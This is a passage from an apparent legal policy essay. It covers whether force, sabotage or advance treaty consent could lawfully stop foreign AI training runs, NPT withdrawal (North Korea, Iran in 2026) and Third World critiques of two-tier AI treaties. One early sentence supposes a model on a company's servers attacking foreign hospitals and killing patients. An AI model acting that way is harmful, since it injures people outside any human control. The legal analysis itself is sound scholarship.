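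That argument depends on knowing which training run will produce such a system, and the MIRI draft limits computation because nobody can reliably predict this. The argument would also apply to every country, since Article 51 gives the United States and China no greater right of self-defence than Brazil. If a run of 10²⁵ FLOP justified an American strike on São Paulo, it would equally justify a Brazilian or Chinese strike on Virginia, because American companies have trained larger models than that.

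The case for force would be stronger if a model on the company's servers were already attacking hospitals abroad and killing patients, and Brazil had tried to stop it and failed. Many governments accept that a cyber operation can be an armed attack if its effects are as serious as those of a conventional one. But Brazil would not have ordered this attack, and perhaps nobody would have. The United States claims a right to use force on the territory of a state that is "unwilling or unable" to deal with an attacker there, as it did against Islamic State in Syria in 2014. Many states reject that doctrine, and no government appears to have applied it to software acting on its own. Even if the doctrine applied, the United States could not lawfully bomb the building if cutting off its power or network connection would be enough.

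### Agreeing to force in advance

A state may consent to foreign military action on its own territory, as Iraq did when it asked for help against Islamic State in 2014. It is less clear whether a state can give that consent in a treaty, years before anyone uses it. Two precedents suggest caution:

- The 1960 treaty guaranteeing the independence of Cyprus let Britain, Greece and Turkey each "take action" to restore the island's constitutional order. Turkey relied on it when it invaded in 1974. Cyprus denied that "action" included force, and the Security Council demanded an immediate end to foreign military intervention.
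- The African Union's founding treaty of 2000 gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state over genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. In January 2016 its members decided not to send a force to Burundi, whose government objected.

The International Court of Justice held in 2005 that the Democratic Republic of the Congo could withdraw its consent to the presence of Ugandan troops without any particular formality. That consent was not a treaty promise to accept future force, so the case does not settle whether a state can withdraw such a promise. The safer view is that a party to an AI treaty could withdraw its consent to an air strike at any time before it happened, even if refusing access to inspectors would breach the treaty. On that view, a clause authorising force would be effective only while the target government still consented.

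Less drastic forms of advance consent would be more reliable. Scher and colleagues want the coalition to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on chips to show whether someone is using the chips to train a new model. Parties could agree that such chips would stop working if their owners broke the rules. Brazil would consent to this when it bought the chips, and no foreign government would have to use force on its soil.

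The parties could not authorise force against a non-party, because their obligations under the Charter would prevail over the treaty. In its 1966 commentary, the International Law Commission gave a treaty contemplating an unlawful use of force as an example of conflict with a peremptory norm. Under Article 44 of the Vienna Convention, a state cannot save the rest of such a treaty by removing the offending clause. If a court read "reasonable measures" in the MIRI draft as permitting parties to bomb data centres in non-party states, it might have to treat the entire agreement as void, including the training limits. A court would probably avoid this by reading the phrase to cover only lawful measures. Drafters could remove the risk by limiting the clause to measures that the Charter permits.

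### Sabotage and the threat of it

Governments might prefer to interfere secretly and without explosions. Secrecy makes a breach harder to prove, but it does not make the act lawful. If Brazil had broken no obligation, the likely legal position would depend mainly on the effects:

| Act against a Brazilian training run | Likely position in international law |
|---|---|
| Spying on the laboratory | No general prohibition, though usually a crime under Brazilian law |
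| Disrupting the run without physical damage | A breach of sovereignty, according to many states; also unlawful intervention if it coerces Brazil over its AI policy |
| Damaging the hardware by remote means | Probably a use of force |
| Bombing the data centre | A use of force, and probably an armed attack that would let Brazil defend itself |

Governments disagree most about cyber operations that cause disruption without physical damage. France holds that such an operation can violate sovereignty, whereas Britain has denied since 2018 that sovereignty alone creates a specific rule against it. The closest precedent for remote physical damage is Stuxnet, the malware that destroyed about a thousand centrifuges at Natanz around 2010. The Tallinn Manual, which experts wrote at NATO's invitation, classes Stuxnet as a use of force but records their disagreement about whether it was an armed attack.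 No government has officially claimed responsibility for Stuxnet, so it is poor evidence of what states believe the law allows.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect that if one state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, at first covertly and if necessary by attacking data centres. Each state would know this and hold back. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They present it as a description of how rival powers would behave and a way to keep relations between them stable, but they do not claim that the attacks would be lawful.

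The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker in law than in strategy. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate against an armed attack, which may be lawful self-defence, whereas under the strategy of Hendrycks and colleagues, a state would threaten to strike because a rival was training a model. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that a threat of unlawful force is itself unlawful. A government that publicly promised to bomb any data centre running a forbidden project could therefore breach Article 2(4) before it attacked anyone. A state that joined an AI treaty because of that threat could argue that its consent was void.

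## What withdrawal clauses allow and North Korea's exit

A state that regrets joining an AI treaty but cannot show that anyone forced it to sign may want to leave. Withdrawal does not require proving that the treaty was void or that another party broke it. In the NPT, the right to withdraw is one of the few rights that nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states hold on the same terms.

### Reading Article X(1)

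Article X(1) allows a party to withdraw if it "decides" that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to all the other parties and to the Security Council, and the notice must state those events.

Article X of the NPT lets a state withdraw if it "decides" that its supreme interests are in danger, so the state judges this for itself and no other party has to agree. Its reason must relate to nuclear weapons, but nobody has authority to rule on a borderline case. The NPT has no court, and the Security Council must be notified of a withdrawal but cannot veto it under Article X. The Council can use the three-month notice period to persuade the state to stay or, if it finds a threat to the peace, to act under Chapter VII.

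Article X does not bar a state that has already broken the treaty from withdrawing. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, however, withdrawal ends only the state's future duties and does not affect obligations and legal situations that arose earlier. A state that secretly diverted plutonium in January and left the treaty in June would still be responsible for the diversion. Proving it would be harder after withdrawal, because a state's main inspection agreement with the IAEA normally lapses when it leaves the NPT.

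### Treaties without an exit clause

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, a party can leave a treaty as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 bars withdrawal unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A party leaving on either of those grounds must give twelve months' notice.

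*Terminating Treaties* (Helfer 2012) describes Article 56 as an uneasy compromise. In 1963 Humphrey Waldock, who was preparing the draft for the International Law Commission, proposed a list under which states could leave alliances and most trade agreements, but treaties of peace and disarmament would continue indefinitely. The drafters disagreed about the list and adopted the vaguer test in Article 56. An AI agreement with no exit clause would have much in common with a disarmament treaty, so a party would probably struggle to show an implied right to leave.

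Claims of unfairness have not freed states from the limits on withdrawal. In 1971 Senegal announced that it was leaving two conventions on the law of the sea because they "profited the wealthier, the better equipped". Britain rejected this, replying that the convention did not allow a party to leave unilaterally. When North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1997, the UN's Human Rights Committee concluded that the covenant's drafters had deliberately omitted an exit clause. The UN Secretary-General considered that North Korea needed the consent of every other party to leave.

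### North Korea announces its withdrawal twice

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not accept full inspections until 1992. Inspectors then found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared, and the IAEA asked to visit two more sites.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 March 1993 | North Korea gives notice of withdrawal, citing an American and South Korean military exercise and the IAEA's request |
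| 11 May 1993 | The Security Council asks it to reconsider, by 13 votes to 0 with China and Pakistan abstaining |
| 11 June 1993 | After talks with the United States, it suspends the withdrawal one day before it would take effect |
| 21 October 1994 | It agrees to freeze its plutonium plants and remain a party, in return for fuel oil and two power reactors |
| December 2002 | With the 1994 deal collapsing over American claims of a secret uranium programme, it expels the inspectors |
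| 10 January 2003 | It ends the suspension and declares that it will be out of the treaty the next day |
| 9 October 2006 | It carries out its first nuclear test |

### Whether the withdrawal was valid

North Korea suspended its withdrawal in 1993 with one day of the notice period left, and argued in 2003 that it needed to wait only one more day. Critics replied that Article X does not provide for suspending a notice. The Vienna Convention allows a state to revoke a notice before it takes effect, and a state that stays in a treaty for almost ten more years has in substance revoked it. The critics have the better argument. Otherwise any party could let all but a day of its notice period run, suspend its withdrawal, and later leave on a day's notice, which would deprive the other parties of the time that Article X gives them.

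The point matters less than it seems, because the 2003 announcement could itself count as a new notice if it properly reached the other parties. In that case, the three-month notice period that began on 10 January would have ended on 10 April 2003.

The other dispute concerns North Korea's reasons for withdrawing. In April 1993 the treaty's depositaries, the United States, Britain and Russia, questioned whether those reasons were extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject matter. North Korea had cited military exercises, which were not unusual in Korea, and inspections, which it had agreed to. In 2003, as Finke notes, it cited hostile American policy and an IAEA resolution. These reasons were somewhat stronger, because in 2002 a leaked Pentagon review had named North Korea as a possible target for American nuclear weapons.

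Helfer explains that an exit which does not meet a treaty's conditions is ineffective, so the state remains a party and may be in breach. If North Korea's withdrawal failed to meet the NPT's conditions, each of its six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017 violated the treaty. But Article X lets the withdrawing state decide whether it has grounds to leave, so North Korea was probably still a party on 11 January 2003 but no longer one after 10 April. If so, its first test did not violate the treaty.

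The treaty's members have never settled whether North Korea is still a party. At a preparatory meeting in 2003, the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat László Molnár, kept North Korea's nameplate himself so that nobody had to decide whether to put it on the table. The usual count of 191 parties still includes North Korea.

Treaty members had reasons to avoid deciding whether North Korea was still a party. If they declared that it had left, they would have seemed to accept that a state can break the rules, leave and keep what it gained. If they declared it still a member, they would have had to respond to a party with nuclear weapons. Either answer could also have complicated the talks on bringing it back. The review conferences work by consensus, so a single objection could have blocked a decision.

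### How the Security Council avoided the question

The Security Council discussed North Korea's withdrawal on 9 April 2003, one day before the three-month notice period ended, and took no action. China opposed a stronger response. The Council imposed binding duties only after North Korea's 2006 nuclear test, when it unanimously adopted resolution 1718 under Chapter VII. The resolution demanded that North Korea retract its "announcement of withdrawal", a phrase that leaves open whether the withdrawal had taken legal effect. It also ordered North Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons and comply strictly with the obligations of NPT parties.

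The Security Council's order made it much less important whether North Korea was still a party to the treaty, because the UN Charter now required the same conduct either way. The Council can therefore take away most of the legal benefit of leaving a treaty, but only if all five permanent members allow it.

In September 2009 the Council, meeting at the level of heads of state and government, unanimously adopted resolution 1887, which addressed future withdrawals without ordering any state to act. The Council undertook to consider any notice of withdrawal without delay and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations committed before it left. It also encouraged suppliers to require in their contracts that a buyer that ended its inspection agreement return nuclear equipment on request or keep it under inspection.

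Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of inspections at the IAEA, proposed that the Security Council go further and adopt a binding resolution in advance. It would require any state that withdrew after the IAEA had found it in breach to keep its existing plants and material under inspection. Non-aligned governments have resisted attempts to add conditions to Article X. They see little reason to accept new duties while the nuclear-weapon states have not carried out their old ones. This is a fair objection to rewriting the right to withdraw, but it is weaker against conditions in a supply contract, because the buyer agrees to them.

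### Iran's debate in 2026

North Korea is the only state that has used Article X(1), but Iran has come closer to doing so since the attacks on its nuclear sites. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council (Khaleej Times, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'*, 2026). Russia, China and Niger voted against. The remaining member did not vote because it had not paid its dues, according to Daily Sabah's *Nuclear watchdog refers Iran to UNSC for first time in 2 decades*.

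The board acted because Iran had not cooperated with an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reported that Iran's foreign ministry blamed any non-compliance on the American and Israeli attacks. The attacks may explain why inspectors have had no access to the bombed sites since June 2025, but they do not explain the traces, which the agency had already been asking about for years. The referral has had little practical effect so far, since Russia and China can veto new sanctions.

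Iranian lawmakers responded by pressing for withdrawal. By 20 September they had submitted a bill to parliament's presiding board, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). A statement signed by 130 of them, which Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT* summarises, complained of "structural discrimination" and gave four main reasons for leaving:

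- International bodies had failed to protect Iran's nuclear sites.
- Enemies had attacked and sabotaged those sites and killed Iranian scientists.
- Iran had not received the peaceful benefits promised in Article IV.
- The IAEA's inspections had become a tool for espionage and political pressure.

The attacks on its inspected nuclear plants give Iran its strongest ground for withdrawal under Article X. Few events could be more closely related to the treaty's subject, and Iran's case here is much stronger than North Korea's was in 1993. Discrimination is a weaker ground, because the treaty already divided its parties into two classes when Iran signed it in 1968, and that division is hardly an "event".

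Pretorius and Sauer (2022) would give the complaint about discrimination more weight. In *When is it legitimate to abandon the NPT?*, they argue that the non-nuclear states accepted the discrimination as temporary, and that their protests at the treaty's meetings have met with "tone-deafness and institutional blockage". Leaving can then be a legitimate way to press for an order in which nuclear weapons are illegal for everyone. This is a reasonable defence of a state that leaves and joins the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. It would not justify leaving to build a bomb, and at least one Iranian lawmaker called in September for nuclear tests as soon as possible.

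Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian diplomat, agrees that the treaty's double standards are serious but thinks Iran should stay. He argues that if Iran left and began work on a weapon, it would be more exposed to attack before it had a deterrent. Article X adds to that danger by requiring three months' notice of withdrawal.

In November, Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the Iranian parliament's national security committee, said that withdrawal bills were ready but that the decision belonged to the state's leadership (TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*). An organisation of university teachers has since sent parliament a bill for "automatic withdrawal", which an attack on Iran's nuclear sites would trigger without a vote (ABNA's *اگر NPT جاسوسی کا ذریعہ بنے تو اس کی رکنیت پر نظرثانی*). Parliament could make the decision in advance through such a law, but Iran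 would still have to notify the other parties, describe the events and wait three months.

On 5 December the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told a conference in Doha that Iran remained a party and was not considering withdrawal. He added that membership "did not protect our nuclear programme", according to ABC Color's *Araqchí afirma que "existe un debate" en Irán* (2026). If Iran did leave, it would still be responsible for earlier breaches. It would also remain subject to the Security Council's old orders on enrichment if France, Germany and Britain are right that those orders are back in force.

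### States that leave a treaty with equal rules

The 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines has the same rules for every party, but in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving it. The last of these withdrawals took effect in February 2026. All five countries border Russia, which never joined, and they wanted the option of using mines against an invasion. They left because of this threat from a non-party, and their treaty partners had not discriminated against them or broken any promise.

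The landmine convention requires six months' notice of withdrawal, and a state that is in an armed conflict when the six months end stays bound until the conflict is over. Ukraine was at war and therefore could not leave, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the convention instead. Several parties objected because the text does not allow suspension.

Privileged states also withdraw from treaties. The United States used a clause much like Article X(1) to withdraw in 2002 from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited American and Soviet missile defences since 1972. An AI treaty that treated all its parties equally could lose members in the same way if a capable state stayed outside.

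### How much notice an AI treaty should require

Finke starts from this danger, imagining that a non-party which had been far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and begins to build a data centre. The fastest schedule for a data centre drawing about a gigawatt is 12 months, but one developer finished a frontier facility in around 4. Finke therefore recommends four months' notice, so that the parties could withdraw before the outsider overtook them. That is short compared with other treaties, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau (2010) studied in *Exit, No Exit*.

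| Agreement | Notice | Other limits on leaving |
|---|---|---|
| NPT | 3 months | The state must cite extraordinary events |
| Finke's proposal | 4 months | The same |
| Landmine convention | 6 months | Takes effect only after any armed conflict ends |
| 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons | 12 months | Both of the above |
| MIRI draft | 12 months | The state could still face "Protective Actions" |
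| Paris climate agreement | 12 months | No notice during the first three years |

Finke's calculation protects a party that needs to leave quickly, but the parties that stay would have different concerns about notice. Suppose Brazil has joined the hypothetical two-tier agreement, which copies the NPT's clause, and owns a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips that runs existing models. The centre could in principle complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in under four days. With the hardware already in place, Brazil could collect the data, hire the researchers and practise on smaller runs while still complying, then give notice and pass the ceiling in its first week outside the agreement.

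North Korea prepared similarly by keeping the spent fuel from its reactor throughout the freeze. In 2003 it began extracting plutonium from that fuel for weapons. In both cases the notice period would be only the time left for diplomacy, because the state had done the slow work before giving notice.

A notice period is more useful if the treaty requires the withdrawing state to act during it. The hypothetical AI agreement could provide that a withdrawal takes effect only after the state has returned the chips it bought as a member or let inspectors make them unusable for training. Article 70 permits this because it applies only where the treaty does not provide otherwise. The same rule would apply to every party but affect them differently. Brazil would lose most of its computing power, whereas the United States, whose companies design the leading chips, could replace its own more easily.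 The United States would also have less reason to leave, because the agreement already exempts it from the ceiling.

The draft by Scher and colleagues relies partly on the threat of force. Its Article XII would authorise parties to take "Protective Actions", up to military strikes on AI hardware, against any state that is developing superintelligence, "whether a Party or a non-Party". A state could therefore leave and still face attack for doing what the treaty forbids. The clause could not make such an attack lawful. Leaving would improve the state's legal position, because parties promise not to treat Protective Actions as aggression, and a state that had left would no longer be bound by that promise.

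### A treaty that nobody may leave

States could agree to an AI treaty with no right of withdrawal at all. Helfer calls them the "undisputed masters" of exit rules, and Kelsen's reading of equality would not prevent such a treaty. A party could still leave if all the others agreed, or it could invoke a material breach or, in rare cases, a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, because a party would then have less need to leave in an emergency.

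The difficulty is getting states to join. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) sets out the theory that an exit clause works as insurance. Governments commit more readily if they can leave when circumstances change, and a long notice period reassures them that others will not leave suddenly. Governments would especially need this insurance with AI, since they cannot know how much a ban on large models will disadvantage them in ten years.

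A ban on leaving could also make the treaty less safe. A government that wanted to train a forbidden model but could not lawfully leave might train it in secret, and the other parties would get no warning.

The Paris Agreement offers a compromise by requiring a minimum period of membership and then a year's notice. The first Trump administration announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but it could not give formal notice until November 2019, and the withdrawal did not take effect until November 2020. The country rejoined under a new president within four months. An AI treaty with the same terms would keep a party under the ceiling for at least four years, if the party chose to obey the treaty.

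## Third World critiques of legal hierarchy and the replies

A two-tier AI treaty could be legally valid and still be open to serious objection. Brazil might sign it without being threatened, vote in its conference and keep the right to leave, yet Brazilian companies would be barred from AI work that American and Chinese companies may do. Critics, many of them lawyers from former colonies, argue that a regime can pass every legal test and still be domination in legal form, partly because powerful states did much to shape the tests.

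### What makes a hegemony legal

The veto is the standard example of legalised hegemony. Under Simpson's fuller definition, the term applies where minor powers recognise the superior status of an elite of states "as a political fact", and this gives rise to constitutional privileges, rights and duties. The elite states keep to "a rough principle of sovereign equality" among themselves.

Legalised hegemony, unlike plain power, requires recognition by other states. The American chip caps of January 2025 were plain power because they needed no other state's agreement. The hypothetical two-tier AI agreement would be legalised hegemony because other states would recognise the American and Chinese exemption by ratifying the treaty. The two powers would have the same rights as each other and would owe the other states some duties in return.

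Simpson's term describes an arrangement without necessarily condemning it. He discusses efforts to constrain hegemony where it threatens the rule of law and to promote it where it might serve a more important political end. He also suggests that one could see the doctrine of preventive self-defence as an attempt to extend legalised hegemony. The attacks on Iran fit that suggestion, because Article 51 gives every state the same right of self-defence, but few states could bomb another's nuclear sites and expect the Security Council to stay silent.

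### From colonial sovereignty to present institutions

Simpson's definition does not explain why the minor powers give their recognition. Third World Approaches to International Law (TWAIL), a school that studies how international law continues colonial hierarchy, offers a historical answer. Mutua (2000), in *What Is TWAIL?*, dates the school's symbolic birth to the 1955 conference of Asian and African states in Bandung, Indonesia. Anghie, Chimni and colleagues, in *Introduction*, describe biases and hierarchies "baked into" international law, so better enforcement of the existing rules would not remove them.

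The argument begins with who counted as sovereign. Antony Anghie, whom Mutua quotes, studied nineteenth-century jurists who regarded European states as sovereign and most other societies as not sovereign. On that view, a European state could do as it wished with an African kingdom, because the kingdom had no legal standing to object. Kelsen's requirement of consent would not have helped the kingdom, because the requirement protects only societies that the law already counts as states.

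Former colonies became states after 1945, but Mutua argues that their independence was largely illusory. They remained dependent on Western capital, and the great powers had already given themselves permanent seats on the Security Council, whose structure he calls "completely indefensible". He quotes Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's first president, on the making of international rules: "we are recipients not participants."

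*International Institutions Today* (Chimni 2004) bases its critique partly on class. It describes a network of international institutions that is becoming a global state and serves an emerging transnational capitalist class, at the expense of poorer people in rich and poor countries alike. This is a problem for any defence based on consent. If Brazil's government signed an AI treaty that benefited a few importers of American models, the state would have consented, but most Brazilians might have gained nothing. Mutua also accuses Third World governments of complicity in the present order. However, there is a reason to treat such consent as legally valid. Foreign judges who set aside Brazil's signature because its government had not served its people would be overriding the political independence that sovereign equality protects.

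Another weakness of the historical argument is that a principle's origins do not determine its later use. Newly independent states used sovereign equality against their former rulers, most visibly in the negotiations on the Friendly Relations Declaration. Sinclair's history of TWAIL and international organisations describes the rising influence of Third World states and movements in those organisations. Mutua himself considers international law "necessary and important", and one of TWAIL's aims is to build an alternative legal order.

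### The colonial ban on guns for Africans

The closest colonial precedent for restricting a dangerous technology is the Brussels Act of 1890, a treaty against the slave trade. The text printed in The London Gazette in 1892 prohibited the import of firearms into a zone of Africa between 20 degrees north and 22 degrees south. The powers justified this on humanitarian grounds, saying that African populations could not survive unless governments restricted the trade in guns and ammunition.

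The exceptions show whom the rules were meant to disarm. Colonial governments could still arm their own forces. Travellers could carry weapons for personal defence if their government vouched for them, and other people could get a five-year licence if they gave enough guarantees. All other imported guns had to go into a public warehouse, and officials would release old-fashioned flintlocks from it but generally not rifles or breech-loaders.

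The UK Treaty Series' *Protocol between the United Kingdom, the Independent State of the Congo, France* (1908) records a later and blunter agreement, in which six colonial governments suspended all imports of firearms "destined for natives" and sales of firearms to them in part of western equatorial Africa. The suspension was to last four years from February 1909 and then continue for two years at a time unless a party gave notice, which only the colonial powers could do.

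Cooper, in *Submission to Committees on Arms Export Controls*, finds mixed motives behind the Brussels Act. A European campaign with real ethical concerns helped win support for it, but a British colonial official also worried about having to "pacify" a continent whose people had "first-class breech-loading rifles". That fear proved realistic in 1896, when an Ethiopian army with modern rifles defeated Italy at Adwa. The 1919 arms convention followed a similar pattern, and an American official later said it was meant "to diminish the power of resistance of the natives". The convention never entered into force, but the European powers informally agreed to apply it in Africa and the Middle East.

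*Zoning Control*, an article on the Act's legacy, argues that the Act's zones gave colonialism a legal justification framed as humanitarian. Cooper (2018), in *Race, Sovereignty and Free Trade*, describes the wider system as one for deciding which "gradations of people" could own which "gradations of weapons". He argues that humanitarian arms control can be compatible with racism and imperial violence, so a good stated purpose does not settle whether a restriction is just. He does not conclude that such arms control is always a pretext.

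The comparison with an AI treaty is limited because the colonial powers did not need the consent of the people they disarmed, whereas Brazil could refuse to sign an AI treaty. The precedent is more useful for checking a treaty's exemptions. If the danger is the technology itself, the treaty should also restrict the governments that wrote it, or those governments should explain why the technology is safer in their hands.

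### Who is fit to hold dangerous technology

Critics often find prejudice in that explanation. In 1999 the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson examined the reasons Western commentators gave for fearing nuclear weapons in the Third World, including poverty, unstable deterrence, and technical or political immaturity. He argued that much the same could be said of the established nuclear powers, which had suffered serious accidents and false alarms, and he called the double standard "nuclear orientalism". In *Civilizational Discourses in Weapons Control* (2020), Ritu Mathur traced the distinction between civilised and uncivilised peoples through the history of weapons bans. Shampa Biswas argued in *Nuclear Desire* (2014) that the concern with stopping new nuclear states makes the weapons look more valuable as a mark of status and distracts from the harm that existing nuclear programmes do.

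The NPT's text gives limited support to the charge of racial hierarchy. It defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before a cutoff date, a rule that included China and excluded Germany, Italy and Sweden. The charge better fits how governments apply the rules. Tannenwald, in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, describes South Korea's anger in 2013, when the United States would not agree to let it enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel, while allowing Japan to do both. Hahm Chaibong, who ran a research institute in Seoul, thought it unfair to refuse South Korea because it "might be like the North Koreans". But the United States could have had a reason other than prejudice to be cautious, since South Korea had admitted in 2004 that its scientists had carried out undeclared enrichment experiments.

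Among the AI proposals, Belfield's chip agreement is the most vulnerable to this criticism, even though any state could qualify under it. Officials would have to decide whether Kenya's or Indonesia's regulation was good enough, much as Western governments once decided whether Japan's courts were. A closed list of two states would not require officials to make that judgment. It would still be better to keep Belfield's open list but publish the criteria, apply them to the United States as well, and let states appeal a refusal.

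### Consent, risks and authorship

The critique raises three objections to a lawful regime. The first concerns consent given without a real alternative. A government that would lose its supply of chips if it refused to sign an AI treaty has a legal choice, but perhaps not a realistic economic one. The reply is that some states have refused and done well. India rejected the NPT, built nuclear weapons and still obtained a waiver from the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Brazil stayed out of the NPT for about thirty years. Both are large countries, however, and their example offers little reassurance to a smaller one such as Malawi.

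Critics also object to the choice of which risks count. The NPT's inspectors look for new weapons programmes, but no comparable body monitors disarmament. An AI treaty might likewise treat a future Brazilian model as a danger while ignoring harm from American models already in use. As an example of such harm, Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac described in *Decolonial AI* (2020) how Cambridge Analytica tested its methods on elections in Kenya and Nigeria before using them in Western ones. Defenders reply that extinction or a pandemic would harm everyone, so a treaty limited to catastrophic risks does not neglect poorer countries, and governments can deal with other harms separately. This is a good defence of a narrow treaty, but it is weaker if the treaty uses up the poorer states' bargaining power and leaves the harms they care about for later.

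The critics' last objection is to rules written by the states they exempt. The nuclear record is less one-sided than this objection suggests. Ireland began the campaign for a treaty, and in 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted Ireland's resolution against the spread of nuclear weapons. Mexico led the negotiation of the 1967 treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone, and proposed a disarmament article for the NPT the same year. Neither country wanted the bomb, and both gained security from their neighbours' promises not to build one. Tannenwald notes that most states still see non-proliferation as in their national interest.

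But the fate of Mexico's proposal also supports the critics, because although smaller states helped write the rules, the exempt nuclear-weapon states kept control of the wording of their own obligations. The proposal would have required the nuclear-weapon states to seek agreements on a list of specific measures, including an end to all tests and the elimination of stockpiles. The superpowers kept the phrase about good-faith negotiation, dropped the list and extended the duty to every party.

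### Injustice without invalidity

A judge could accept all of these criticisms and still have no ground for declaring the treaty void, because critics usually allege injustice rather than armed coercion or conflict with a peremptory norm.

TWAIL scholars can answer that the validity of treaties signed under economic pressure supports their case. Such treaties are valid partly because the critics' predecessors lost the argument about coercion at the Vienna conference. This is a sound reason not to treat legality as proof of fairness, but it gives an excluded government no legal argument to make in court. The critique is therefore more useful to negotiators and to states deciding whether to ratify.

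Defenders of hierarchy also warn that rejecting it may leave only unregulated power. If Brazil and others refused a two-tier AI treaty, the United States and China would still have their models, and the United States could still decide alone who gets its chips. The treaty would at least give Brazil a vote in the conference and a promise of access. This is a strong reply to anyone who would abolish unequal institutions without replacing them. Mutua wants a replacement but does not describe it in detail. Modirzadeh (2023) refers to the school's "unfulfilled promise" in the subtitle of *Let Us All Agree to Die a Little*. The reply is much weaker where powerful states would accept a more equal treaty if others insisted.

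### Whether unfairness changes what states do

Conservative critics of arms control doubt that fairness matters in practice. They argue that states decide about nuclear weapons on security grounds and that complaints of injustice are a "cynical rationalization" for those who want the bomb. Tannenwald, in *Ethics & International Affairs*, points out that many of the states that complain are not seeking nuclear weapons. She argues that resentment mainly makes them unwilling to accept new duties, such as stricter inspections or tighter rules on withdrawal.

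Her examples support this, but most of them have a second explanation:

| State | What it did | Unfairness it complained of | Other likely motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Blocked talks on a treaty to end production of nuclear material for weapons | India's waiver | India could build up a larger stockpile |
| Egypt | Walked out of an NPT meeting in April 2013 | Broken promises about a Middle East free of such weapons | Pressure on Israel, a rival |
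| South Korea | Insisted on its right to enrich and reprocess | Japan and European states may do so | Becoming a nuclear exporter |

Tannenwald concedes that security and economic interests may play a part, but considers the evidence for the fairness explanation strong. That evidence would be stronger if it relied less on diplomats' statements, because governments that refuse for selfish reasons usually claim to be acting on principle.

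The IAEA's Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access, provides a rough test of whether resentment usually prevents new commitments. States without nuclear weapons bear most of the burden, yet more than 140 states have accepted it. Brazil, Argentina and Egypt are among those that have not. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy made accepting further NPT restrictions conditional on the nuclear-weapon states' progress towards disarmament. But Brazil also wants to keep its centrifuge technology from foreign inspectors, so it is unclear whether resentment explains its position.

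The evidence suggests that perceived unfairness makes some influential states refuse new obligations but seldom makes them break existing ones. Despite decades of complaint, only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the NPT, and it cited inspections and American threats.

That would be a greater problem for AI than it has been for nuclear weapons. The amount of material needed for a bomb changes slowly, but better algorithms could make a computation ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP too high within a few years. An AI treaty would therefore need frequent tightening, and resentful states tend not to cooperate with such changes.

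### Objections to an American and Chinese duopoly

The autumn 2026 agreement between Washington and Beijing to hold regular talks on AI drew objections of this kind in Asia. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an article in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, warned that the dialogue could become an effort to set rules for everyone else. It urged India to help define an AI "incident" and a "capability threshold" before the two powers settled both terms. It also recalled India's argument that governance must not become a way to freeze the capability gap.

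In October a writer in The Jakarta Post complained that Southeast Asia has no seat at the talks, although its banks, ports and governments will soon depend on American and Chinese systems. Many of its countries also lack the means to test advanced models. The writer also objected that the two powers had agreed to too little, since their talks established no shared standards or binding restraints.

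These are newspaper arguments, and neither alleges a breach of international law. Some of them could become legal claims if the two powers went further:

| Objection | Legal or political now | What would make it a legal claim |
|---|---|---|
| Two states negotiate without the others | Political: states may choose whom they negotiate with | They try to bind states that have not consented |
| They define the thresholds | Political | They change a treaty party's duties without a power it granted |
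| A ceiling would freeze the capability gap | Political | An export ban breaks trade rules, or a named state breaks a promise of access |
| Poorer states cannot test models | Political | A treaty promises help that never arrives |
| The talks neglect other harms | Political | A state fails in an existing duty to prevent harm abroad |

A further argument, from human rights law, relies on Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. China is a party to the covenant, but the United States has signed without ratifying. The article could support a demand for access to medical or educational models. It would be a weak basis for claiming a right to train a frontier model, because people can benefit from a technology without their country developing it, and the covenant allows limits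 that promote the general welfare.

The two newspapers also differ on what a treaty should do. India mainly worries that others might stop it from catching up, so it would have reason to oppose a low ceiling even if the ceiling applied to everyone. A Southeast Asian government with no frontier laboratory might welcome that ceiling if it had a say in setting the level and received help testing the models it imports.

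## Writing the same rules for every state

A low common ceiling would not remove India's worry about catching up, because American and Chinese companies have already trained models far above it. Whether equal rules lead to a fair result depends partly on how a treaty treats what some states already have. The Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) made states destroy their stocks, whereas the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) would let the nuclear powers keep everything they had learned from testing.

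### Destroying the stockpiles

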